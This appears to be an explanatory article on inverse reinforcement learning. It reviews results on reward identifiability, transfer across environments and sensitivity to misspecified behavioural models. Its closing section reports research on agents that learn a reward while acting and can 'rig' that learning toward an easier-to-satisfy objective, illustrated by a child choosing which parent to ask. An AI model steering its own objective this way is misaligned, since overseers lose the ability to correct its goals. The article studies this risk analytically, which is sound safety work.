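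An agent on a ledge illustrates redistribution. It can stay where it is, for a reward of 0, or jump and land on a goal or in a hole with probability 1/2 each. A jump is worth 1 on average whether the goal is worth 2 and the hole 0, or the goal 0 and the hole 2. With β = 1, the agent jumps about 73% of the time under either reward function, and watching it for longer only gives a more precise estimate of that percentage. But if the agent can walk to whichever place it likes, it goes to the goal under the first reward function and into the hole under the second.

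Redistribution also covers changes to the rewards for impossible steps, which have probability 0 and so don't affect any average. On the frozen lake, an agent that reaches square 6 can't leave, so a reward of a million for moving from square 6 to square 9 wouldn't change its behaviour.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate work out which of these ambiguities remain when the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and has the right behavioural model.

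| Assumed demonstrator | What remains open | What the inferred reward gets right in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β known | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy, β known | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same best actions | The best policies only |

The table has no separate entry for constant shifts because adding a constant is the same as shaping with an equal potential on every state. Rescaling is missing from the first two rows because doubling every reward would make the demonstrator's choices less random, which an observer who knows β would notice. If β is also unknown, the observer can't determine the reward's scale either, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

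An optimal demonstrator's behaviour is consistent with far more reward functions. The observer can give each state any value ψ(s), then choose rewards so that the expected value of R′ + γψ(s′) equals ψ(s) for the best actions and falls below it by any amount for the others. The behaviour therefore provides no evidence of how bad each mistake would be. An agent that always fetches the Frisbee might regard the hole as a disaster or as no worse than standing on the ice. If it sometimes made mistakes, and fell into the hole less often than it wandered about, an observer could start to tell which.

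Even the last entry in the table requires a demonstrator who shows every optimal action. If an agent always takes the same one of three equally short routes, the observer can't tell whether the other two are as good. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward may then have the wrong set of optimal policies.

### Telling present rewards from future ones

A demonstrator may choose an action because it pays now or because it leads somewhere good. Behaviour depends on Q, which adds the two together. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what this hides when the demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, also known as entropy regularisation. Take the demonstrator's policy π and any function v that gives a number to each state. Exactly one reward function produces π and makes v(s) the value of each state:

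f(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Since v can be anything, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping, with −v as the potential. If v is 0 everywhere, only the first term is left, and the demonstrator likes each action for its own sake. Any other v gives a demonstrator who cares about the future but behaves in exactly the same way.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. An open 3×3 grid with four moves per square has 36 unknown rewards. The policy gives only 27 independent numbers, because the four probabilities on each square add up to 1. The nine missing numbers are the values of v, one for each square.

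Cao and colleagues then prove that if an observer watches two demonstrators with the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. The environments can differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities. Each demonstrator's behaviour leaves its own v undetermined, but the formula must give the same f for both. On the grid, this gives 36 equations in 18 unknowns.

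Suppose, for example, that the jumping agent is moved to a second environment, where a jump reaches the goal 80% of the time. An agent that values the goal at 2 and the hole at 0 now expects 1.6 from a jump, and jumps 83% of the time. An agent with the opposite values expects 0.4 and jumps 60% of the time. An observer can tell the two apart by whether the agent jumps more or less often as its chance of reaching the goal improves.

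The theorem assumes that each state and action has the same reward in both environments. An observer therefore can't assign the jump a fixed reward of 1, because 1 was an average over possible landings, and that average changes with the odds of each landing. The goal and the hole have to be states with their own rewards. In real applications, someone has to decide which features of the situation the demonstrator cares about before the theorem is useful.

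### How different must the environments be?

Cao and colleagues' condition for "different enough" is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, then stack these pairs for all the actions. Here I is the identity matrix, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations the observer has. Each further expert raises the required rank by |S| but also adds equations.

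Two environments on a grid of 100 squares passed the test. They differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray, which was set to 20% in one and 40% in the other. Two discount factors in a single environment also passed. In both cases, the researchers recovered the true reward up to a constant.

However, Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors suffice only when the agent's actions differ enough in where they lead. The actions on the ledge don't differ enough. A patient agent and an impatient one may jump at different rates, but neither can choose between the goal and the hole, so comparing the agents doesn't reveal which place they prefer.

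A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment, because an agent with one step left has less future to consider than one with five. For an open 3×3 grid, a result from Cao and colleagues implies that five-step episodes are enough if the agent starts in a corner and the observer knows its policy at each step and the reward for its final position.

An observer cannot infer some preferences from behaviour, however many experts it watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any world with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or a market price. If an agent gets 5 extra points whenever the wind blows from the north, every policy earns the same bonus, so the bonus never affects the agent's choices.

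### When the ambiguity does no harm

An observer doesn't always need the true reward function. Skalse and Abate call an application tolerant of the ambiguity if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer there. For example, an observer can train a second agent for the same environment with any reward function that fits a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, because all of them rank the policies in that environment in the same order.

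The same can hold in a new environment. Consider two agents on the ledge, both with β = 1:

- One values the goal at 2, the hole at 0 and the act of jumping at 0.
- The other values the goal at 1, the hole at −1 and the act of jumping at 1.

If the chance of reaching the goal is p, both agents expect 2p from a jump, so they jump equally often at any odds. An observer who has seen them at two different odds can predict how often they will jump at all others without knowing which agent has which values. The difference in values matters only if the agents can get into the hole without jumping, since the second agent would then stay out and the first wouldn't care.

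Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this weaker requirement too. Any reward that fits the experts already observed is good enough for a new environment exactly when observing an expert there would rule out no more rewards. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states, where the true reward could not be identified because the wind was exogenous. After four experts in different winds, adding more ruled out no further rewards, and the recovered reward produced an optimal policy in winds that none of the experts had faced. In an economic model of a firm's investment, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full identification, but the recovered reward still predicted behaviour when productivity was much more volatile. The reward became fully identifiable when they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities.

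Behaviour doesn't reveal preferences about exogenous variables, but this causes no problems as long as the agent can't influence them. A trading program that learns from small investors, who can't move prices, gets no evidence of how they would like prices to move. Its reward function may therefore contain an arbitrary preference about prices, which could affect its behaviour if it later trades on a scale that moves them.

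### When it does harm

Skalse and Abate prove that an inferred reward can fail once the transition probabilities change, even slightly. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, the maximum. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as 1.

This is possible because the hidden differences can be any size. On the ledge, rewards of 1,001 for the goal and −999 for the hole also average to 1. If the chance of reaching the goal rises from 50% to 51%, the average reward for a jump rises to 21, or falls to −19 if the two rewards are swapped.

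Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem when the reward is shaped. If an agent with γ = 0.5 is given the reward with a potential of 500 on square 5, it discounts the penalty for leaving the square to 250, while the bonus for arriving is still 450. With no time limit, its best policy is to step on and off square 5 forever and never fetch the Frisbee. A potential of 2,400 has the same effect at γ = 0.89, which is barely different from the original 0.9.

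These are worst cases, and ordinary assumptions rule many of them out. If every reward on the ledge must be between −2 and 2, the change to 51% moves the value of a jump by at most 0.02. Penalising large weights, as IRL methods often do, has a similar effect. But limiting the rewards doesn't help once the agent can choose where to land, because 2 for the goal and 2 for the hole are both within the limit.

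### Narrowing down the candidates

Researchers have recently taken three approaches to the rewards that remain: keep the whole set and shrink it, pick one reward to represent the set, or collect better evidence.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep a set of possible reward functions instead of choosing one. They assume that someone can state, for each demonstrator, an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible total reward. They then discard every reward function that would put any demonstrator over the limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and if the stated limits are correct, the true reward function is never discarded. With enough varied demonstrators and fairly tight limits, the truly optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every remaining reward function, even though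 no one demonstrated it.

In one test by Kim and colleagues, a 20×20 grid had 20 portals and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Under the reward recovered from one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy scored 0.389 below the best possible total. With 20 demonstrators, the gap was 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, the gap only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated the demonstrators' detours as evidence of what they wanted. The researchers also trained a small language model to score chains of arithmetic tool calls, using five demonstrators who each knew one tool. It scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the maximum-entropy version did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

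The approach depends on the stated limits, which the researchers admit may be unavailable in practice. A constant reward also passes every test, since it makes all behaviour equally good. To rule this out, they pick the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, represent the set of candidate rewards by its average. They weight the candidates so that every policy the expert might have shown counts equally, which the usual uniform weighting does not do. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert who can reach every state, the average, after rescaling, is ln π(a|s). This is also the reward of Cao and colleagues' demonstrator who likes each action for its own sake.

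If the behavioural model is right, the best policy under the average reward is also best under the true reward in the original environment. In a new environment, the policy only minimises the average loss over the candidate rewards, which tends to mean repeating what the expert did. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow controls on a grid, and their agent still favoured the expert's arrows, which now moved it the opposite way. On the ledge, the average reward favours jumping even if every jump now ends in the hole. Using the average reward is a sensible hedge for someone with no other information, but a designer who cares where the agent ends up has other information and should use it.

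### Choosing where to watch

Collecting more demonstrations in the same environment doesn't help identify parts of the reward that have no effect on behaviour there. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in an inferred reward falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But they weight the error by how strongly each part of the reward affects behaviour, so parts with no effect get no weight. On the ledge, more data would improve the estimate of the goal and hole's combined value but not of the difference between their values.

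Active IRL therefore lets the learner choose what to observe. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then selects the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

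After the warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the set has an extra error from any part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and further demonstrations in the set can't reduce this error. The proofs assume a finite set of small environments and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

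The researchers trained each method on 100 demonstrations and tested it on 1,000 unseen environments. In one kind of training set, the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual. The table shows the worst loss in the unseen environments (lower is better).

| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
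|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying actions in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Variety made the biggest difference in the evenly varied set, where it hardly mattered how the learner chose. With only one environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying the expert's actions in both sets. This isn't a general rule, since Rawat and Rust's four-legged ant coped with disabled legs because of an inferred reward. But the single-environment result is a reason not to assume that a reward will transfer better than a copied policy just because it is a reward.

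Active choice helped most in a set of 100 random mazes, where 20 demonstrations chosen this way did as well as 100 spread evenly. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert cut off from every goal wanders at random, which shows that it values all the squares it can still reach equally. The version without a warm-up beat the version with one, although the proofs cover only the version with a warm-up.

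### An agent that has seen one lake

Suppose an observer has watched the hole-seeker only with the hole on square 8, and so has seen its behaviour in at most nine of the lake's 18 states. As with the Frisbee and square 6, "reach the hole" and "reach square 8" both fit that behaviour. So does "reach square 8 in this layout and the Frisbee in the other".

An agent that learns its objective by watching the hole-seeker has the same problem, but it has to act on one of the candidates. Which one it gets depends on the method's tie-breaking rule or on the features its designer chose. If the features include "in the hole" but not the square numbers, IRL will infer a liking for holes, and the recorded behaviour will appear to support that inference. Similarly, an agent trained by reward can learn a proxy goal when several goals would have earned the same reward in training.

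The hole-seeker's behaviour in the two layouts would show whether it follows the hole or the square. It still wouldn't show whether the agent is better off on days when the hole is on square 8, because the agent can't move the hole. This gap matters only if the agent gains that ability.

A designer who knows where the new agent will work can check whether the remaining ambiguity matters by working out the best policy there under each candidate reward. If the policies are the same, any of the candidates will do. Otherwise, the designer needs a demonstration from a world where the candidates lead to different behaviour. For the hole-seeker, that means a few episodes with the hole on square 6.

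## What if the assumed link between objective and behaviour is wrong?

An observer with the right behavioural model can learn most of what matters about a reward function by watching behaviour in enough different environments. But real demonstrators don't follow any of the three standard models exactly. Skalse and Abate note that data from people differ detectably from data simulated with those models. If an observer uses one of these misspecified models, the model's errors can carry over into the inferred reward.

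A good fit doesn't show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum-causal-entropy model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance. Suppose a walker goes into a snow-covered hole nine times in ten because they can't see it. The observer will still find a reward that fits perfectly, with the hole worth ln 9 more than the alternative.

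### What each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in a behavioural model are harmless. They call a model robust to a kind of demonstrator if every reward function consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour under the model is close enough to the true one. The same must hold when the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes, and the model must never rule out the observed behaviour. "Close enough" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

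| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are the likeliest and every action is possible | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model can be somewhat wrong about the demonstrator's behaviour and still work if the observer only needs the best policies. On the lake, a demonstrator might take the best move on each square only 30% of the time. As long as every other move is less frequent, the observer will recover the right routes, though not how much the demonstrator cares about them.

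None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Under each one, the observer can't rule out shaping or redistribution of the reward because those changes cancel out, but they do so only for a particular discount factor and particular transition probabilities. If the observer assumes different ones, changes that look harmless to the observer would alter what the demonstrator does.

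Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences. Suppose someone with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 is indifferent between a coffee now, worth 1, and a slice of cake ten steps later. The cake must then be worth 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 will value it at 1/0.95¹⁰, or about 1.7. If a biscuit is worth 2, the observer will wrongly conclude that this person would choose it over the cake if both were available immediately.

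In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, but left the question for later work. The following year, they found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward.

### How far off the reward can be

To say how wrong a reward is, one needs a distance between reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called a STARC metric, which takes three steps:

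1. For each reward function, consider all the versions that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, and keep the one with the smallest numbers overall.
2. Rescale the result to length 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between the Frisbee, plain ice and the hole. One reward function gives them 100, 0 and 0, and another gives them 100, 0 and −100. Step 1 here amounts to subtracting the average, and the distance between the two functions is 0.26, even though the Frisbee is the best choice under both.

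On this scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. A reward function that makes every policy equally good is 0.5 from any that doesn't. (Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the typical distance between unrelated reward functions, but their formula gives about 0.71 for two at right angles.) A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward function.

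A model is ε-robust to a demonstrator if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. For the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, this holds exactly when the demonstrator acts as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of the true one. An observer using either model can therefore tolerate exactly those errors that are equivalent to a small change in the reward.

Skalse and Abate prove, however, that if a demonstrator's behaviour differs even slightly from what either model predicts, the model guarantees no bound below 1 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. At the junction, an agent with β = 1 chooses the hole 50.25% of the time if it values the hole 0.01 more than the Frisbee, and 49.75% of the time if it values the hole 0.01 less. If an unnoticed bias moves an agent from one figure to the other, the observer will infer the opposite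 of the agent's true preference.

In this example, the error reduces the reward by only 0.01 per choice. The metric ignores scale, so it counts reversing a faint preference as a complete failure. Skalse and Abate agree that very small rewards matter little by themselves, but they prove that excluding them doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out through shaping and leave behaviour to depend on a tiny remainder.

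If the observer is slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, so the inferred reward may be as far from the true one as a reward under which all behaviour is equally good.

The discount factor causes trouble because bonuses and penalties like those on square 5 cancel at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.89. If they are large enough, a demonstrator with γ = 0.89 will go out of its way to cross the square, and an observer who assumes 0.9 will have to attribute the detour to some other attraction. If no reward could exceed 100 in size, however, the demonstrator could gain at most 1 from each crossing.

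For transition probabilities, Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Here are two reward functions that produce the same behaviour on it:

- The first pays 1 for any movement with a rightward part and −1 for any with a leftward part.
- The second pays −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward movements.

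On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns 1 on average under both reward functions, trying to move left earns −1, and trying to move up or down earns 0. But on dry ground, where the agent never slips, it moves right under the first reward function and left under the second. An observer who mistakes the slippery grid for a dry one will infer that the agent prefers moving right under either reward function.

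These are worst-case results. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model fails their test if even one pair of reward functions causes trouble. Excluding implausible reward functions might restore some guarantees, but only if the true one isn't excluded. In the simple case where only one possible step in the environment earns a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because the best policy is the same at every γ.

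### Wrong biases and wrong options

Experiments with simulated people suggest that a wrong model of behaviour matters in ordinary cases too. *Human irrationality* (2021) inferred rewards from demonstrators with several kinds of irrationality, in randomly generated worlds and a driving task. It did this once with the correct model of each irrationality and once assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Using the wrong model made the inference worse by far more than the irrationality itself did, and with the correct model, the irrationality sometimes improved it.

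One of the simulated people looked at most four steps ahead. In a gridworld, this person went to a nearby reward because the other reward was too far away to see. A Boltzmann-rational person would have gone to the nearby reward only if the distant one wasn't much larger.

Suppose the near reward is 1, the distant one is 10, and there is no discounting. With β = 10, an observer using the Boltzmann model gives the trip a probability of about e⁻⁹⁰ under the true rewards, so a single trip is enough to make the observer reject them. Skalse and Abate report in their review of this research that such errors shrink as the behavioural model improves, so a partly corrected model is still worth having.

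An observer can also be wrong about what the demonstrator could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they are effectively unable to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot moves its beliefs towards the opposite reward.

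In the lake example, this can happen in a single step. Suppose a demonstrator values the Frisbee at 4, plain ice at 0 and the hole at −4, with β = 1, but the only available move is into the hole. An observer who thinks all three moves were available gives this step a probability of about 1 in 3,000 under the true reward and 98% under its reverse. The step therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed reward by e⁸, or nearly 3,000. An observer who knew that no other move was available would have learned nothing about the reward from it.

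The opposite error would have done much less harm. If all three ways had been open and the observer had thought there was only one, the observer would have wasted useful evidence but drawn no false conclusion. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* likewise finds that some errors about the options do less harm than others, and suggests that designers could deliberately err towards the less harmful kinds.

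### When the errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a very small error in the model of the demonstrator can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a demonstrator who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

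Under an additional assumption, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

(2/c) × (average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. The assumption, strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option better never turns someone against it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate won't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

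The guarantee is weak for demonstrators who almost always do the same thing, because a smaller constant c makes the factor 2/c larger. For a single choice between two outcomes with β = 1, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one outcome. The factor is then at least 8 for an even choice, 22 if the demonstrator picks the same outcome nine times in ten, and about 2,000 if it does so 999 times in 1,000.

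In gridworlds and the game Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of behaviour didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward, both for simulated biases and for a bias derived from real people's play. Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it measures error by the numerical difference between reward functions, which can be tiny even when the rewards are opposite. They also point out that the theory leaves open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. These criticisms of the theory are fair, but the experiments still suggest that the worst cases aren't typical.

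Villin and colleagues later proved a similar result for rewards that have to work in new environments. They allow for an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or whose actions are more or less random than the learner assumes. The loss from using the learned reward is then at most the usual sampling error plus the expert's shortfall, up to constant factors. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the shortfall, so with enough of them the reward transfers about as well as the expert performs.

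If the learner's only error is its assumed value of β, the upper bound on the shortfall grows with (true β / assumed β − 1)². This term is 0.01 when the expert's β is 10% lower than assumed and 0.25 when it is half the assumed value. Villin and colleagues proved this result but didn't test it with misspecified experts.

Villin and colleagues' result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's. Villin and colleagues assume that a single reward function near the true one explains what the expert does in every available environment. This is much like Skalse and Abate's 2024 condition that a tolerable error must amount to a small change in the reward. The disagreement is less about the mathematics than about how often real errors meet that condition.

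A slightly careless person probably meets the condition, but the short-sighted person doesn't. They ignore a reward of 10 when it is six steps away but collect it from three steps away, so an observer would have to assign it a low value in one environment and a high value in the other. Even when the condition holds, the inferred reward transfers as well as the expert performs, so it is useful only if the expert performs well.

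### Can simplicity separate wants from mistakes?

An observer who doesn't trust any fixed model could try to infer the demonstrator's reward and irrationality together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is never enough to identify them. They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so the demonstrator might want anything and be irrational in a way that fits the behaviour. Unlike ambiguity about the reward alone, this ambiguity doesn't necessarily go away when the observer watches the demonstrator in more environments.

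An agent that is trying to help therefore has no safe course of action. Whatever it does, under some possible reward it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake. For example, suppose the hole is worth either 1 or −1 to someone and the Frisbee is worth the opposite. Delivering the wrong one loses 2 compared with delivering the right one. Flipping a coin loses 1 on average whichever reward is true, and no other choice has a better worst case.

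Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that several absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. For an agent that always walks straight to the hole, these would be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
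- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each move it actually makes and 0 for any other, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for each move it actually makes and 0 for any other, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

The argument compares program lengths. A planner and a reward that explain the behaviour can be turned into a program that reproduces it by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Each of the absurd explanations consists of that description plus a short instruction, so it is close to the minimum length. A sensible account of a person also has to specify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer.

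Ruling out the absurd explanations wouldn't be enough, because every sensible explanation has a reversed version of nearly the same length that predicts the same behaviour. For example, an agent that walks to a hole might love holes and plan well, or hate holes and plan as badly as possible.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. This dependence on language weakens the argument about absurd explanations more than the argument about twins, because the twins will have similar lengths in any language that can reverse a sign with little code.

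*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up blog post by one of the paper's authors, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one people use. The choice does matter when the theories are about rewards, because someone may act on those rewards. A robot trying to help the agent would push it into the hole under one explanation and pull it out under the other.

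Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people want or how they plan. They call these normative assumptions because they can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree about when someone is irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One modest assumption would be that the agent gets what it wants more often than it would by acting at random. This rules out the reversed twin of a competent agent, as well as the first and third absurd explanations, but not the second.

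Researchers have tried stronger assumptions. Some build particular biases into the behavioural model, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards or avoid risk. Others learn the model from data in a separate step, but Skalse and Abate report in their review that this has run into significant practical problems. One could also treat biases as sensible shortcuts for the environments in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult, and note that it would assume people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they don't.

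The argument shows that an observer has to assume something about the demonstrator's rationality, but not that reasonable assumptions are hard to find. People infer each other's wants every day, and Google Maps has improved its routes with IRL. But if an assumption is wrong, more data from the same demonstrator may not reveal the error.

### Accidents that look like preferences

A learning agent can violate the assumed link between reward and behaviour without having any human biases. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and IRL researchers both infer preferences by assuming that people choose rationally. But to learn, a Q-learning agent has to keep trying actions that look worse. In one common scheme, it takes a random suboptimal action with probability ε and otherwise takes the best action it knows.

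Suppose an agent at the junction prefers the Frisbee. If ε is 0.1, it goes to the hole one time in ten, and an observer using the Boltzmann model correctly infers this preference. If ε is 0.6, as it might be early in training, the agent goes to the hole six times in ten, and the observer wrongly concludes that it prefers holes.

The counting agents on the lake also began by exploring. While their preferences were still flat, curiosity and chance determined whether they reached the hole or the Frisbee first. By our own reasoning, this is equivalent to β = 0 in the Boltzmann model when inferring which one they preferred, since preferences have no effect on choices at that value.

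Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to value the hole at 1 more or 1 less than the Frisbee. Each time the agent goes into the hole when it could have gone to either, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it prefers the hole by e^β.

| β | Odds that it prefers the hole, after one fall | After five falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 148 to 1 |

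At β = 0, the agent's preferences don't affect how likely it is to fall in the hole, so a correct update leaves the observer's beliefs unchanged. The counting rule ignores β and treats every fall as evidence that the agent likes holes. After five falls, it gives the hole six times the goal's count, whether the agent chose the hole or stumbled into it. This ratio isn't directly comparable to the numbers in the table, because it measures how strong a preference is, while the table shows how likely it is that one exists.

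Later falls don't correct this. Once the counts favour the hole, the agent goes there because of the early accidents, so later falls aren't independent evidence that those accidents were a good guide.

The objection applies more to anyone who treats the preferences produced by active inference's counting rule as a discovery about what is worth wanting than to the rule itself, which isn't presented as a way to estimate a hidden reward. A designer who hopes the agent will work out the task for itself would be open to the objection.

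A designer could try to fix the rule by counting only outcomes that the agent chose because it preferred them. But an agent with flat preferences never chooses an outcome for that reason, so its counts would never change and it would never come to prefer anything. It can form a preference only if the rule also counts outcomes it reached by accident, or if the designer puts a preference into the starting counts.

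## Can an agent influence the objective it is learning?

The counting agent learns to prefer holes by falling into them, but it never falls in to acquire that preference. An agent that learns which actions raise its eventual reward could begin to choose actions because they change its preferences. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Such an agent's actions partly determine the evidence it gets, and so which reward function it learns. If one reward function is easier to satisfy than another, the agent scores better by learning the easier one.

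Designers could prevent an agent from influencing its objective by finishing the learning before the agent starts to act. But a good reason to let the learning continue is that a person who stays involved can correct a badly specified reward when the agent finds an exploit.

### A child asks a parent about a career

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker reward function, R_B, gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1, on the assumption that a banker's rewards come more easily. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final.

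In general, a learning process gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent values a policy π at

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

It therefore judges each possible future by the reward function it would have learned by the end of that future. A future in which the child hears "banker" is worth 10 to it, and one in which it hears "doctor" is worth 1. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what it believes about its parents:

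- Uninfluenceable. The child believes that its parents agree, and that "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. The right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either parent only reveals it. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where μ is the environment, so the agent learns about its reward function only by learning which environment it is in.
- Unriggable but influenceable. The child believes that each parent's answer is an independent coin flip. A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Here that average is half R_B and half R_D, whichever parent the child asks.
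- Riggable. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". The expected reward function depends on whom it asks, so the child picks its own objective by picking a parent.

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't push the result in a direction it knows in advance, but there is still no fact about the world that determines the right career. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain that banking is right if it asked its mother, and that medicine is right if it asked its father. If a fact about the world already determined the right career, both conclusions would have to be true, but they contradict each other.

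### How the definitions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect a question to shift their beliefs in a particular direction, because the beliefs they might hold after the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, average out to what they believe now. For the same reason, if the environment fixes the reward function, the agent's actions can't shift the expected reward function.

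Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. When the parents' answers are independent, the child's expected reward function starts at (R_B + R_D)/2. Hearing "banker" from either parent shifts it by (R_B − R_D)/2, and hearing "doctor" shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The proof gives each environment a reward function equal to this starting point plus the shifts from every answer available there, including answers the child never asks for. If both parents would say "banker", the reward function is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, and if they disagree it is (R_B + R_D)/2. A child who hears "banker" from its mother averages these two and gets R_B, as before, because the two possible shifts from the father's answer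 cancel out.

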